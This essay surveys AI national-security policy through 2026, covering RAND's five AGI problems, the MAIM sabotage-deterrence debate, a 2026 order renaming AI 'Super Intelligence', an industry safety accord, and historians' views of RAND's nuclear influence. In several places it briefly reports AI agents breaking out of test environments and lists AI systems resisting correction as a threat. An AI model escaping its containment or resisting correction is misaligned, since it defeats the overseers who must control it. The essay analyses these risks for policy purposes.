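In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. Mitre ran the RAND division that studies global and emerging risks, which is separate from the federal centers. He and Predd did not predict when general AI would arrive. They thought it plausible enough that the government should plan for it, and they sorted the possible dangers into five problems:

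1. **Wonder weapons.** The first country to get general AI might suddenly gain a decisive military advantage, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not strike back. Few new technologies have worked this way, but the atomic bomb came close.
2. **Shifts in national power.** General AI might instead change the balance more slowly, through the economy, science and military organization. The country that benefits most might be the one that adopts the technology best, which need not be the one that invents it.
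3. **Nonexperts who can make weapons of mass destruction.** A model could act as a patient tutor, explaining each step and correcting mistakes. This is the problem that researchers study as uplift.
4. **Artificial entities with agency.** An AI system might act on its own in the world, pursuing aims that nobody gave it and resisting correction.
5. **Instability.** Governments might take dangerous risks because they believe a rival is about to win, whether or not it is.

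Mitre and Predd advised against building a strategy around any one of these problems, because a remedy for one can make another worse. If the United States speeds up its own research, a rival is less likely to get a wonder weapon first but has more reason to panic, and American developers have less time to make their systems controllable. If developers publish model weights, American businesses can adopt AI faster, but people who want to make a pathogen can also use the models.

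The instability problem draws most on RAND's nuclear work. Wohlstetter's point that waiting can look worse than attacking applies equally to a government that expects to lose an AI race, so beliefs about AI can cause a crisis even if they are wrong.

Mitre and Predd attached no probabilities to the problems on their list. An official can therefore use it to check a plan for omissions, but not to decide how to divide a fixed budget among the problems. The label "general AI" may also encourage officials to wait for an announcement that it has arrived. RAND was already running uplift trials in 2023, and agents broke out of test environments in 2026, without any agreement that the models involved were general AI.

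### The case for deterrence by sabotage

A month later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed an answer to the instability problem called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a name modeled on Brennan's MAD. Three people outside the federal centers wrote the paper. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google who had chaired a national commission on AI and security. Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, the company that later built the government's chemistry test.

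Their argument runs as follows:

1. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, progress could accelerate sharply. If research went ten times as fast, a decade of advances would take a year, and a rival working at the old speed would fall nine years further behind.
2. The leading country would then either control a superintelligence, and with it perhaps every other country, or lose control of it. Both outcomes threaten its rivals' survival.
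3. Rivals will therefore not sit and wait. They can spy on the project, sabotage it from inside, attack its computers or power supply over the internet and, as a last resort, bomb its data centers.
4. These attacks are fairly easy, because frontier AI depends on large, expensive sites that are hard to protect.
5. Every country can foresee this, so none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed, and each has a reason to hold back or to accept limits that others can check.

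According to the paper, the great powers were already in this situation. To make it more stable, the paper recommended that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, place data centers away from cities and find ways to verify what each side was doing. Deterrence was one part of a strategy that also included keeping AI chips and model weights away from terrorists.

RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr responded within days in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They welcomed the attempt to think about stability but doubted the comparison with nuclear weapons. MAD discouraged two countries from using weapons they already had, whereas MAIM is meant to stop a country from acquiring something, which makes it closer to a threat of preventive war. They also doubted that a country could reliably cripple a rival's program, and thought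 an attack on a nuclear power's data centers could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence takes many forms and need not copy the nuclear one. They argued that spies could learn enough about a frontier project because it employs thousands of people, and that governments could settle the details of a red line by talking to each other. They considered an unrestrained race worse than deterrence and a treaty with no threat behind it unreliable, and they asked the critics what they would do instead.

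### Four conditions that nuclear deterrence had

A rival's AI program is harder to observe than its missiles. Satellites can photograph missile silos, though Americans still badly overestimated the Soviet missile force in the 1950s. Satellites can also photograph a data center, but the images don't show whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and Khoja say spies could fill that gap, but RAND's security levels are meant to keep such spies out. If American developers reached SL5, Chinese officials would know less about what they were building and would have to guess.

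Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put the danger point at AI systems that carry out AI research largely by themselves, but developers approach that point gradually, so it is harder to recognize than a nuclear attack on a city. A laboratory where AI writes half the code may become one where it writes nearly all of it and chooses the experiments, without crossing a clear line on any particular day. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, still regards automated AI research as the critical step. In a recent essay quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), he found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

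The most serious objection to calling MAIM stable is that the threat of sabotage lasts only until a rival succeeds, because a country with a superintelligence might be able to block any further attack. A government that waits for better evidence may therefore lose its chance to act. RAND saw the same defect in unprotected bombers, which were useful only to the side that struck first. A submarine, by contrast, can fire after its country has been destroyed, so its threat lasts as long as the submarine does.

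McNamara's figures for assured destruction were a judgment, but both governments knew that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, whereas sabotaging an AI project mostly delays it. Suppose the leading country is six months ahead, each successful attack delays it by two months, and half of all attempts succeed. Its rival needs three successes, and on average six attempts, to draw level, and the leader may retaliate after the first attempt. If the lead is only one month, a single success is enough. The threat therefore weakens as the lead grows, and a country pulling away is the case the authors fear most.

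Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make a good case that a government facing a rival's superintelligence would consider sabotage. Their case that the prospect of sabotage would reduce tensions is much weaker, because it relies on a comparison that fails on most of these points.

### Congress writes about general AI

Congress took up the subject in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1535 required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must propose how the Pentagon should evaluate, adopt and govern AI systems more advanced than any existing at the time, including systems that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence. It must also study which technologies might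 lead to such systems, what rival countries are doing, and how people would remain able to override them. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027.

RAND's list of five problems includes both competition with rivals and systems that escape human direction. The overlap is weak evidence of influence, since many people were writing about both by 2025.

Congress avoided defining general intelligence by describing the systems as more advanced than existing ones. That description becomes outdated quickly, because any model better than the best one of December 2025 meets it. The committee's subject therefore already includes products that people can buy. Its focus on future systems comes from the phrase about general AI, which Congress largely left the Pentagon to define.

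### The executive branch renames AI

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other material that is not law. According to a passage reproduced in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting.

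The renaming took about a week. Trump had promoted the name at the United Nations General Assembly, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), he then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and "super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. The order mentions no other consultation.

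The administration says it is replacing the term "artificial intelligence" because the technology has outgrown it. In the order, Trump said that the newest systems go well beyond copying or automating specific human mental skills, and that they amplify human ingenuity in science, medicine and almost every other field. The argument has some merit, since the term dates from a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop and the best models now outperform experts at some difficult tasks. But it supports renaming only frontier models, and the order renames all artificial intelligence.

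The order takes its definition from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. That law covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Spam filters and programs that recommend films both fit this definition. The law firm Wiley concluded in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order changes federal terminology but not which technologies federal law covers. Another firm, Arnold & Porter, reached the same conclusion in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

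| Where the words appear | Term | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's book, 2014 | Superintelligence | A future intellect far better than people at virtually everything |
| Authorization act, 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | Part of a wider group of systems more advanced than those of 2025 |
| Federal statute | Artificial intelligence | Machines that predict, recommend or decide for goals people set |
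| Executive Order 14434 | Super Intelligence | The same machines as the federal statute |
| White House accord, 2026 | Super Intelligence, in the title | Controls on frontier models |

Agencies do not have to rewrite contracts, regulations or other documents they have already issued. The order set no date for switching, and the White House was slow to start. On October 2 the government's AI.gov site used "AI" 45 times and never used the new name, according to Inside the Suits, but by October 29 it had dropped "AI". Other agencies use both terms. Giella found that the Energy Department had announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, and that half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

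States and Congress can ignore the order. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies the next day to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would use the new term only for a model that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super intelligence". Researchers use the term in roughly the same way.

### What the accord requires

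Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day as the order. Despite its title, the two-page accord concerns frontier models. The accord, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", makes each company responsible for the safety of its own technology (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord*).

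The companies agreed to four layers of checks. They will monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and use, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. An internal team will confirm that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An outside auditor will independently assess the same controls, and an independent committee of each company's board will receive the reports.

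The monitoring is also supposed to keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links this wording to incidents disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models reached beyond their test environments. These 2026 incidents seem to have shaped the accord more than any strategist's paper did. Reports of its contents mention neither general AI nor any agreement with rival countries about how far to develop AI.

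The September text gave no dates. On December 3, the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and agreed on a timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out that timetable.

| Date | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
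| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These are modest steps. To meet the December deadline, a company only has to sign a contract with an auditor, and Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline to finish. The companies set their own minimum standards. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying only that each company "will aim to" have a board committee meet.

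The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, a company that missed a deadline would risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure but would face no legal penalty under the accord.

### What the new name costs

Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the ban as aimed at one type of AI, but officials who follow the order would use almost the same term, "Super Intelligence", for every type. Under the order's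 definition, a ban on Super Intelligence would outlaw spam filters, and a promise to promote it would include the systems that Sanders and Casar want to prohibit.

A separate term for a future system also lets people say that it has arrived. If a government laboratory built a machine that met Bostrom's definition, the laboratory could not announce this by calling the machine Super Intelligence, because every earlier report would have used that name for ordinary software. The Pentagon's committee has a related problem. Its report on general AI will discuss a possible future system, while the executive branch already uses the grander name, Super Intelligence, for its current systems.

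Under MAIM, each country watches for signs that a rival is making a bid for superintelligence. Because the American government now uses that word for ordinary AI projects, it is no longer useful to foreign governments as a warning, and they will have to rely more on evidence that is harder to get. Foreign governments might also be misled, though their analysts know about the order and are unlikely to mistake a science grant for a bid for dominance.

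For companies, the effect is mostly extra work. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that they may see "SI" in federal documents while statutes, state laws and contracts still use "AI", and that the two terms may not always refer to the same systems. A glossary can largely solve this minor problem.

Researchers can still write "artificial superintelligence" when they mean the future system, so the distinction survives outside the executive branch. Whether it survives in federal law depends on Congress. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition of Super Intelligence and say whether it should replace or expand the existing definition of AI. If Congress adopted the order's usage, the law would have no separate word for systems that exceed human abilities. If it followed Lieu instead, the term would mean nearly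 all software that makes predictions in agency reports, but a rare kind of machine in statutes.

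## How far the analysts changed policy, and what scholars say was lost

The executive branch adopted the word "superintelligence" in 2026 but not the meaning researchers gave it. Historians of nuclear strategy have long argued about how often the same thing happened to RAND's ideas, and whether officials who used the analysts' words also followed their advice.

### The strategists as authors

The journalist Fred Kaplan gave the best-known account of the analysts' power in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983). His publisher describes it as the story of a "small group of men" who shaped American policy on how to use the bomb. Much of his evidence concerns who briefed whom. An episode in *Scientists At War*, his American Heritage article from the same year, shows how persuasive such evidence can look.

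In 1951 Ernst Plesset, the head of RAND's physics division, learned that a hydrogen bomb would probably work. He arranged for RAND to have a study of its effects ready by the time Los Alamos announced the news. Plesset and other physicists drew circles showing how far each bomb's damage would reach, and Charles Hitch, Bernard Brodie and the missile specialist Jim Lipp laid them over maps. They found that 55 bombs of 20 megatons each would destroy the 50 largest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. Lipp worked on Western Europe, where using the bombs on the battlefield would kill nearly two million people in the best case. He left the project after three weeks.

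In March 1952 Plesset briefed the secretaries of defense and state, and a RAND vice president repeated the briefing for President Truman. Kaplan writes that the briefing turned Secretary of State Dean Acheson in favor of the bomb and built support for a second weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore that September.

The dates weaken this claim. In January 1950, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, on the recommendation of a committee that included Acheson. RAND may have strengthened a decision he had already made, but it probably had more influence on the new laboratory.

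The officials also chose which parts of the briefing to accept. Brodie had concluded that bombing Soviet cities no longer served any purpose, because the Soviets would destroy American cities in return. Few of his listeners adopted this view, but many liked his suggestion that the bomb could stop the Soviet army on the battlefield.

Kaplan's case is stronger for the 1960s, when McNamara hired RAND analysts as top aides. Two other RAND alumni, Andrew Marshall and Fred Iklé, helped write Pentagon guidance in 1982 that called for forces able to fight a "protracted" nuclear war. But Kaplan also found that officials backed away from applying the theories whenever they faced an actual crisis. According to an Arms Control Association review, his later book *The Bomb* focuses on presidents and their advisers, who met steady resistance from the generals in charge of the weapons.

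### Analysts as providers of reasons

The historian Bruce Kuklick thinks the analysts mattered much less. In *Blind Oracles* (2006), he argued that many brilliant thinkers provided, at best, a rationale for policies that officials had adopted for political reasons. According to a review in the history magazine Origins, he found that the Air Force of the 1950s generally ignored RAND's suggestions unless they justified a bigger budget. President Eisenhower disliked abstract theories. In a 2008 essay, *The State and Its Servants*, Kuklick wrote that intellectuals "frequently legitimated action, but they did not energize it".

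Kuklick's main example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He thinks the Soviets gave way because they had far too few missiles to compete with the United States, whereas strategists later treated the crisis as a success for carefully graduated pressure. He also thinks Kennedy's advisers failed to see how much the Soviets feared a West Germany with nuclear weapons, a fear he considers a main reason they put missiles in Cuba. The intellectuals around Kennedy tended to be more belligerent than he was, so the crisis might have gone worse if they had been making policy.

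Vietnam is harder to fit into Kuklick's argument. He holds that officials misread the missile crisis as proof that graduated escalation worked, and then tried it in Vietnam. If so, a mistaken idea helped determine how the United States fought a war. That matters even if the government would have fought anyway, as Kuklick could argue. He still wanted officials to have experts, and asked only that the experts show more humility.

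### Why the ideas outlasted the advice

Neither account explains why officials still talk about second strikes and counterforce if the Air Force so often ignored RAND's recommendations. In *Wor(l)ds of Dr. Strangelove*, a doctoral thesis at Central European University, Szalai (2014) looked for the answer in three RAND projects.

| Project | How RAND presented it | What happened to the advice | What lasted |
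|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic bombing study, 1950 | Difficult mathematics and simulated campaigns | The Air Force rejected it | Mainly a lesson for RAND about presentation |
| Bomber bases, from 1953 | Charts, maps and simple language | The Air Force accepted the warning but few of the proposals | Vulnerability and second-strike deterrence |
| Counterforce, around 1960 | Arguments suited to the Air Force's quarrel with the Navy, and later to McNamara | Officials adopted parts of it and soon dropped the promise to spare cities | The belief that a nuclear war could be controlled |

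Szalai's summary of the second project is harsher than the 1953 record supports, since the Air Force did decide to fight from American bases. But the contrast with the failed 1950 study is useful, because RAND's analysts had since learned to speak to officers in terms the officers already used. Edward Barlow of RAND recalled that they would disagree with an Air Force position and explain why, while trying not to sound critical. Officers who remembered Pearl Harbor needed little persuading that a surprise attack was possible.

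The Air Force then used RAND's ideas for its own purposes. One Air Force paper presented counterforce as a form of arms control, on the grounds that more accurate weapons would need less explosive power. An Air Force general wrote that the deterrent effect of nuclear forces was "only a peacetime by-product" of their ability to fight, nearly the reverse of what RAND had argued in 1956. The Navy and other services began setting up research groups like RAND because a service without analysts was at a disadvantage against one with them.

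Szalai concludes that the ideas lasted because people with different aims could use them to make their own policies sound rational and scientific. How well the ideas described a nuclear war mattered less, since nobody had fought one. He measures influence by the spread of beliefs as well as by changes in policy, which makes it harder to say when an analyst has failed. His account does allow for failure, since the 1950 study failed to spread its beliefs or change policy. The presentation changed between the first two projects, but by 1953 the Soviets also had more bombs and the danger was easier to believe in.

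### What would count as proof

Evidence of influence is scarce partly because good analysts hide it. Albert Wohlstetter told an interviewer that an analyst who wants a policy changed should let the decision maker think the change was his own idea, and that you "frequently have to obscure your tracks somewhat". Research organizations have an incentive to publicize their influence when they write their own histories or ask for money.

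Access to officials is also weak evidence that analysts changed policy, although they can do little without it. Frank Stanton, a RAND trustee, said in an oral history from Columbia University Libraries (2006) that RAND's work could not have been considered without attention from the top of the Air Force. RAND had the same access when the Air Force rejected its 1950 bombing study.

The historian David Rosenberg defined nuclear strategy more strictly, as "concrete decisions regarding war plans, budgets, forces, and deployments" rather than concepts and policy statements. Francis Gavin quotes him in *Rethinking the Bomb*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, and uses the distinction to separate what strategists wrote from what officials announced, what the military built and what presidents believed.

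Assured destruction does badly on Rosenberg's test. After signing the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses, the United States developed the MX and Trident D-5 missiles, which were accurate enough to attack Soviet weapons. A policy of assured destruction would have required only a modest force able to retaliate. Gavin calls the popular story of the strategists overstated and misleading "at best".

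However, Rosenberg's test can miss the important influence analysts have when they change the questions officials ask, even if officials then choose their own answers. In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND where to put its bases, and by 1953 it was asking whether its bombers would survive.

A historian can also look for unusual details that appear in both the analyst's paper and the official document. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 50 percent chance that the drafters of a security rule used RAND's report on AI model weights. If 90 percent of drafters who used the report would require a program against insider threats, but so would 60 percent of those who had not, finding that requirement raises the probability only to 60 percent. If 90 percent of drafters who used the report would limit how fast data can leave a server, but only 5 percent of the others would, finding that limit instead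 raises the probability to about 95 percent. This is why a shared phrase such as "human judgment" is weak evidence that drafters used a particular paper.

An organization needs less persuading to make a decision that suits it. The Air Force's retreat in 1953 from a base plan with billions of dollars behind it is therefore better evidence of RAND's influence than the Air Force's enthusiasm for counterforce in 1960, which supported its budget requests.

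### What the language left out

Officials can receive an idea unaltered and still be misled if its vocabulary leaves out what matters most. Carol Cohn made this criticism after spending time among nuclear strategists in the 1980s, an experience she described in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987). She attended a two-week summer program, where the calm discussion of nuclear war left her "aghast, but morbidly fascinated," and then stayed on at a university center for defense technology and arms control.

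Cohn called the strategists' language "technostrategic". Some of it was euphemism, such as "collateral damage" for dead civilians. She thought a deeper problem was that the language described events from the point of view of the weapons. "Fratricide", for example, meant one American warhead destroying another. An analyst could discuss at length which side would have more warheads left after a nuclear exchange but had no technical term for what happened to the people.

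Carol Cohn expected to learn the language of nuclear strategy and then use it to argue with the men who spoke it. Instead, she enjoyed speaking it, and it made her less afraid. The strategists treated her as ignorant or naive when she used ordinary English. They listened when she used their terms, but she could no longer say what she wanted to. The word "peace" was not in the vocabulary, and the closest term was "strategic stability".

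Cohn was one observer at one center, with no comparison group of strategists who used plainer words. Kaplan's account of the hydrogen bomb study gives her some support. While making the first calculations at RAND, Hitch, who had assessed bomb damage in World War II, barely spoke to his wife when he came home. Kaplan writes that later analysts used such figures casually. The language may explain this, though people also get used to things through repetition.

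People in the strategists' own field have also complained about the jargon. Gavin cites a 2016 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which linked poor morale among the military personnel responsible for nuclear weapons to the lack of a clear explanation of what the weapons were for. Scholars still appear to find Cohn's criticism useful. IGCC (2025), the University of California institute that hosted the conference where she first presented it, published an essay about her paper.

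### Who is most certain

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied a different loss, the loss of doubt about missile accuracy. For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he interviewed many of the people who had designed and managed American missile guidance systems. Officials quoted a missile's accuracy as a single figure, the radius of the circle in which half the warheads should land. Engineers based this figure partly on test flights, most of which went from California to a lagoon in the Marshall Islands. In a war, the missiles would fly north over the Arctic, where small differences in gravity might push them all slightly off course. Critics argued that the tests could not rule this out.

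MacKenzie found that the people most certain of the missile figures were the managers and officers who relied on the missiles but had not done the measurements. The engineers who produced the figures were less certain because they knew how many assumptions went into them. People who opposed the missiles, or were committed to a rival such as the bomber, doubted the figures for other reasons. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle.

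An official who receives a RAND briefing is usually in MacKenzie's "certainty trough", less aware of an estimate's uncertainty than the people who made it. A company that quotes "SL4", for example, passes on none of the disagreement among the experts RAND interviewed. MacKenzie's finding suggests asking the people who made an estimate how it could be wrong. This helps less when the analysts themselves are overconfident, as RAND's were about the number of Soviet missiles.

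### Wilson on "stability"

Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, makes a broader charge in *Strange Stability* (2025). The book examines the doctrine of strategic stability, which holds that peace is safest when neither side could gain by striking first. Wilson rejects as a myth the usual account that scientists and strategists used this idea to restrain the arms race.

Wilson argues that the idea was neither natural nor inevitable. According to a profile of him on the film site Labocine, its promoters took it from technical modeling in economics and in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. In those fields, a stable system returns to balance after a disturbance, as a thermostat returns a room to its set temperature. The word "deterrence" was also borrowed. In an excerpt from the book, Wilson traces the noun to T. B. L. Baker, an English criminologist who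 wrote about punishment in the 1850s.

Wilson also examines the scientists' financial interests. According to a Publishers Weekly review, the scientists who advised the government and warned the public also developed the weapons, for private companies and on federal projects. Wilson describes their position as "development without deployment". A scientist could oppose fielding a new missile defense while supporting the research for it and earning a living from that research. In a 2025 interview with the Harvard Gazette, Wilson said the advisers "wore a progressive face" but ended up protecting existing arrangements and shutting out more radical changes.

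The idea is not wrong just because the word for it was borrowed. RAND's point that exposed bombers tempt both sides to shoot first rests on arithmetic that anyone can check, and it would hold under another name. A financial interest does not refute an argument either. Wilson's evidence does more to weaken the claim that these advisers were impartial and the assumption that limiting deployment was the boldest policy available. Even so, the 1972 treaty did limit deployment, keeping both countries from building nationwide missile defenses for thirty years.

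J. Nathan Matias, who researches technology and society, drew a parallel with AI in an August 2026 post that discusses the book and shares its title, *Strange Stability*. He had been reading scientists' warnings about a catastrophic technology, and the warnings turned out to date from 1968. The parallel is a reason to ask who pays today's experts, but it doesn't show whether their warnings are correct.

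### The case for simplifying

Decision makers cannot use an analysis they don't understand, so analysts have to lose some of the content to have any effect. RAND's 1950 bombing study, the clearest example, had more mathematics than the base study but far less influence. Officials also have to defend their decisions to people with even less time, and "our bombers would not survive" is easier to defend than a model with hundreds of variables.

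An omission matters most when it would change the decision. RAND's briefers left out most of their calculations when they told the Air Force that its bombers were exposed, but a general who read all of them would have reached the same view of the danger. Officials who took up Brodie's idea about the battlefield ignored his conclusion about cities, which was an argument against their own war plan. The missile officers in MacKenzie's account could plan sensibly with one figure for accuracy, as long as nobody proposed a surprise attack that depended on the figure being exactly right.

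Analysts can protect an important caveat by building it into the short version of an idea. "SL3, as experts scored attacks in 2024" is only a few words longer than "SL3". This works only if the analyst knows how officials will use the idea, and the history of counterforce suggests that analysts often don't. Daniel Ellsberg warned his colleagues to design their case for officials above the Air Force as well. They did reach McNamara, but he used a commencement speech to present publicly what they had seen as a last hope for limiting a catastrophe.

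### Sponsors, secrets and foundations

Some distortion happens before an analyst writes anything, when somebody decides which questions to pay for. The federal centers' contracts require them to be objective, but a sponsor approves their work and renews their agreements. Szalai describes how the Air Force tightened its control over RAND while it was in disputes with the Navy in the late 1950s. RAND's leaders responded by looking for other clients, and a center with several sponsors can more easily risk displeasing one of them.

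Secrecy gives sponsors another kind of control. RAND could not study atomic weapons seriously until 1947, when General Curtis LeMay pressed the Atomic Energy Commission to grant clearances to a few RAND analysts. Owing its access to LeMay gave RAND a reason to stay on good terms with him. Secrecy also reduces criticism from colleagues. An electronic door separated RAND's physicists from everyone else, and some of the people who did calculations for the hydrogen bomb study did not know that the study existed. Outsiders could not check the results for decades.

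Much of RAND's work on AI risk has avoided both problems because private donors paid for it and RAND published it, but the private funding has raised a different objection. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has long prioritized catastrophic risk from AI. Politico also reported that Executive Order 14110, which RAND staff had helped draft, contained reporting requirements for the most powerful models that closely matched the foundation's aims.

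RAND did not deny its part in the order, and its spokesman answered that RAND exists to do research and get it to policymakers. In a recording that Politico obtained, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told his staff that the National Security Council and the Defense and Homeland Security departments had asked for the analyses because they were worried about future AI systems. The same month, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties complained that the Commerce Department's plans to fund outside research on AI safety lacked openness. RAND was reportedly among the intended partners.

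RAND's four federal centers spent about $235 million in federal research money in fiscal year 2024, roughly sixteen times the amount of the gifts. But the gifts were large for a new subject, and a foundation can create a research program that no agency has requested.

It is harder to show that the funding shaped RAND's conclusions. In January 2024, a month after the Politico article, RAND published its trial with twelve teams, which found that AI models did not significantly help in planning a biological attack. A donor worried about AI is unlikely to have wanted that result. The White House had also obtained promises from leading AI companies in July 2023 to test their models for dangerous abilities, so the order extended a policy already under way. The evidence suggests that the funding influenced which dangers RAND studied more than what it found.

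### AI safety as a security matter

Other scholars study what happens when experts and officials start treating a subject as a matter of national security. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account in *Security* (1998). They argue that an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the audience accepts that it justifies emergency measures. This can bring money and quick action, but it also takes decisions away from ordinary public debate. The theory covers how people come to accept a threat, not whether the threat is real.

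Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues applied a similar approach to the researchers themselves in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They described how web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions had built a community with largely the same ideas about catastrophic risk. Agreement within such a community is weaker evidence than it looks, because its members' views are not fully independent.

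Heidy Khlaif and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, went further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argue that AI companies and safety organizations have replaced established engineering standards with vaguer terms of their own, which they call "safety revisionism". In their view, talk of an arms race then makes it easier for the military to adopt systems that would fail the older standards. Their model is the risk thresholds of the Cold War, which they say society had accepted.

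The nuclear record supports only part of this. Engineers could test a strong link against a stated limit, and nothing as definite exists for a frontier model. But the public never debated the 1968 limits on accidental detonation, which Carl Walske based on his own guess at what people would accept. Khlaif and West also regard the existential risks as speculative. That argument became weaker after AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026.

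Their complaint about vocabulary has held up better. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, the government said the renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The next month, Wired reported that the American institute had sent its outside partners a new research agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". Both governments still listed weapons and cyberattacks among their concerns. Unfair treatment by algorithms was already affecting people, but it was harder to describe as a threat to the nation.
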